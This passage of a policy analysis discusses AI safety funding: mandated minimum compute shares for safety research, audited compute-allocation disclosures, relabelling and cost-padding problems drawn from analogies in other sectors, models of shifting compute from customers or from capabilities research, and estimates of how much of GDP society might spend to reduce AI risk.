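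The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, made more detailed proposals in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). It suggested that American developers could be required to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities research. Developers would also have to publish the results of the safety research and most of the code. A company that presented capabilities research as safety research would then pay for work it had to share with its competitors.

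The safety minimum would start at around 5% and rise as auditors learned how to run the system. The starting level would be low enough to be acceptable even if companies used all of it for capabilities. However, companies may keep their newest models out of safety experiments if publication would require them to reveal how those models work.

In November the group turned to checking how companies use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly any rule to slow AI development needs audited reports of this kind, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody was watching. A week later, Dean and Larsen set out how the reports could work:

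1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and with what data.
2. AI systems and people classify the jobs, and convert the time on different chips into a common unit.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

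Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures where false statements carry penalties, such as in their financial reports. They warn that executives might still lie, or that staff might classify projects generously without meaning to deceive. They think extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be tolerable for a rule about capabilities research but could hide much of a safety budget.

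Dean and Larsen also propose moving compute out of capabilities research. In their illustration of a hypothetical company, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of compute. The shares for safeguard classifiers and for research with hardly any effect on capabilities each rise from 4% to 11%, and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. About 70% of the compute moved out of capabilities research therefore goes to serving customers. The proposal is mainly a way to slow AI development, but it also raises safety spending. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say they are not very confident in any detail.

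Developers have agreed to much less. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord under which they monitor their models and independent auditors assess the controls. As Gan points out, the accord does not set aside any compute for safety research. In *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were asking of governments and found varied proposals without clear rules.

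### The case for and against minimum shares

A minimum share can work even if buyers are indifferent and λ is zero. It can also help companies that want to do more safety work but fear losing a race. In the racing example, a rule requiring both developers to test would raise each one's profit from $80 million to $95 million.

The strongest objection to a minimum share is that it measures effort rather than safety. Anthropic's first classifiers against weapons-related requests added 23.7% to compute costs, and their replacements add about 1%. Under a minimum share, the switch would have counted as a large cut in safety spending, and the company would have had to spend the savings on other safety work.

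American health insurance shows that this can happen. Since 2011, insurers have had to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care and improving its quality. Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone (2019) found in *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* that insurers below the minimum closed nearly the whole gap through higher medical claims, and premiums did not fall. Some of the extra money may have bought useful care, but the rule removed a reason to control costs.

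Relabelling is the other well-documented problem. China gave companies a lower tax rate if their research spending passed a set share of sales. Zhao Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, estimated that relabelled expenses made up 24% of the research spending companies reported. AI developers could relabel a lot of their spending, because so much of their work improves both safety and capability. Westover and Sheffield note that a rule could prevent this by counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work, but the company then couldn't use the rest of its compute to improve safety.

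The rule's effect on sales depends on whether it covers every developer or only one. If safety rises from 8% to 25% of a developer's costs and the developer cuts nothing else, its total costs rise by about 23%. If the rule covers every developer and they all pass the full increase on to buyers, sales fall by about 6%, using the earlier industry elasticity of 0.3. If it covers only one developer, whose elasticity is 1.4, that developer's sales fall by about 25%, and many of those customers go to companies that do less safety work. The developer could avoid raising prices by taking the money from capabilities research, but its models would then fall behind.

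Foreign competitors are harder to cover. AI Futures Project estimated that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, and that China would need longer, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. On that view, the United States could slow down by itself for a while, but not indefinitely.

A fixed share may also apply at the wrong time. AI Futures Project considers fixed shares worse than well-run limits on risk, because fixed shares gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. Limits on risk would let a developer move faster when it had good evidence of safety and give it a reason to choose safer designs. But they would depend on assessors' judgement, so companies could pressure the assessors, and a government could use the limits against a company it disliked.

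The Institute for Progress, a think tank, makes a related case for conditional rules. Because slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth, the institute would move resources out of automated AI research only if that research passed a threshold of severe risk. This avoids an unnecessary slowdown, but it requires someone to measure the risk in time, and a company that has never reported its use of compute could not comply quickly.

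A government could also require a level of safety and let developers decide how to reach it. Tsoy finds that minimum safety levels raise investment, whether they apply to the company that provides a model or to the firms that use it. Strict minimums reduce profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. A required safety level seems better than a minimum share for everyday errors that testers can count, because a developer can benefit from finding a cheaper method. It is much less practical for frontier-risk research, where nobody yet knows how to measure success.

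### Taking compute from customers or from research

If a regulator requires more compute for safety, either customers or capabilities research will have less. Gan compares these two options for a lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, the model's 18-month period of rapid progress carries a 75% chance of losing control of AI. Gan took that probability from an example by the AI Futures Project and did not estimate it independently.

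The regulator tries to reduce this risk without costing customers more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces all later risk. If s is its share of compute, knowledge grows at

½ + ½√(s / 5%)

times its original rate. Half of the learning continues without any dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns. If customers give up 9.8 percentage points, safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8%, but knowledge grows only 36% faster. That still reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

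A lab can reduce the risk further, to 51%, with the same loss to customers if it puts more than a third of its compute into safety at the start and less later. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, and early compute is worth less to customers because the models are weaker. Allowing cuts in capabilities research as well lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

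Moving compute to safety from capabilities research reduces risk by 25% more than moving the same amount from customers, because slower progress leaves more time to learn before each new capability arrives. It also delays the end of the period, when the lab no longer needs capabilities research and can use those chips for something else. If customers could use all those chips at once, they lose a lot from the delay, and Gan finds that taking the safety compute from customers straight away sacrifices less. The reverse is true if customers could use less than 63.5% of the lab's compute when the period ends.

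The answer also changes if capabilities research starts with more than 64% of compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. At least 73% of Anthropic's recent compute spending did not go to serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capabilities research. But not all of that 73% is research, so the research share could be below 64%.

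These results depend on strong assumptions about how productive safety research is. If the lab learned nothing from this research, moving compute to it from capabilities research would increase the total risk, because the lab would spend longer with each dangerous model. The main results also assume that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. In a test where the danger continues, a fixed rule with the same limit on customers' losses leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%. The model also covers only one regulated lab and represents its rivals by a 12-month limit on delays. It is more useful for showing what the choice depends on than for setting a percentage.

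### How much society might want to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of the lives at stake. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

The best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

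Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk when safety spending rises by 1%. If effectiveness is 0.01, the risk is 1% and a life is worth 180 years of consumption, multiplying the three gives 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

Jones considers these values cautious. In the main version of the model, the 1% risk arises within ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that part. The best share is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, and the best share is at least 1% in 65% of them. These figures exclude any benefit to future generations. But in a third of the simulations, the best share is zero, because the risk is very small or spending does too little to reduce it. In the main version, the best share also drops to zero if spending is five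 times less effective.

One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion, according to DT Next's *Future-proofing*. That is 250 times the $1.2 billion that the developer in the disclosure example would spend, and more than four times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. None of the minimum shares above would raise developers' safety budgets to that level. But the total doesn't all have to go to research. Jones compares it with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States "spent" about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity, so the cost of slowing AI down could reasonably count too.

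Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and use the money for safety research. If Anthropic had still bought the same amount of compute in 2025, a 10% tax on that spending would have raised about $680 million, nearly three times the estimated cost of the compute it used for safety research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof suggests a tax that rises with the amount of compute a company uses for research, below a hard cap. If a tax applied only to capabilities research, companies could save money by relabelling that work as safety research. A tax that applied in only a few countries would encourage developers to rent chips elsewhere.

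The revenue could pay for frontier-risk research that no customer would buy, and it could do so regardless of a developer's own λ or ε_S. Developers might then do less of this research themselves. Independent researchers would also need access to the newest models, which they could not get with money alone.
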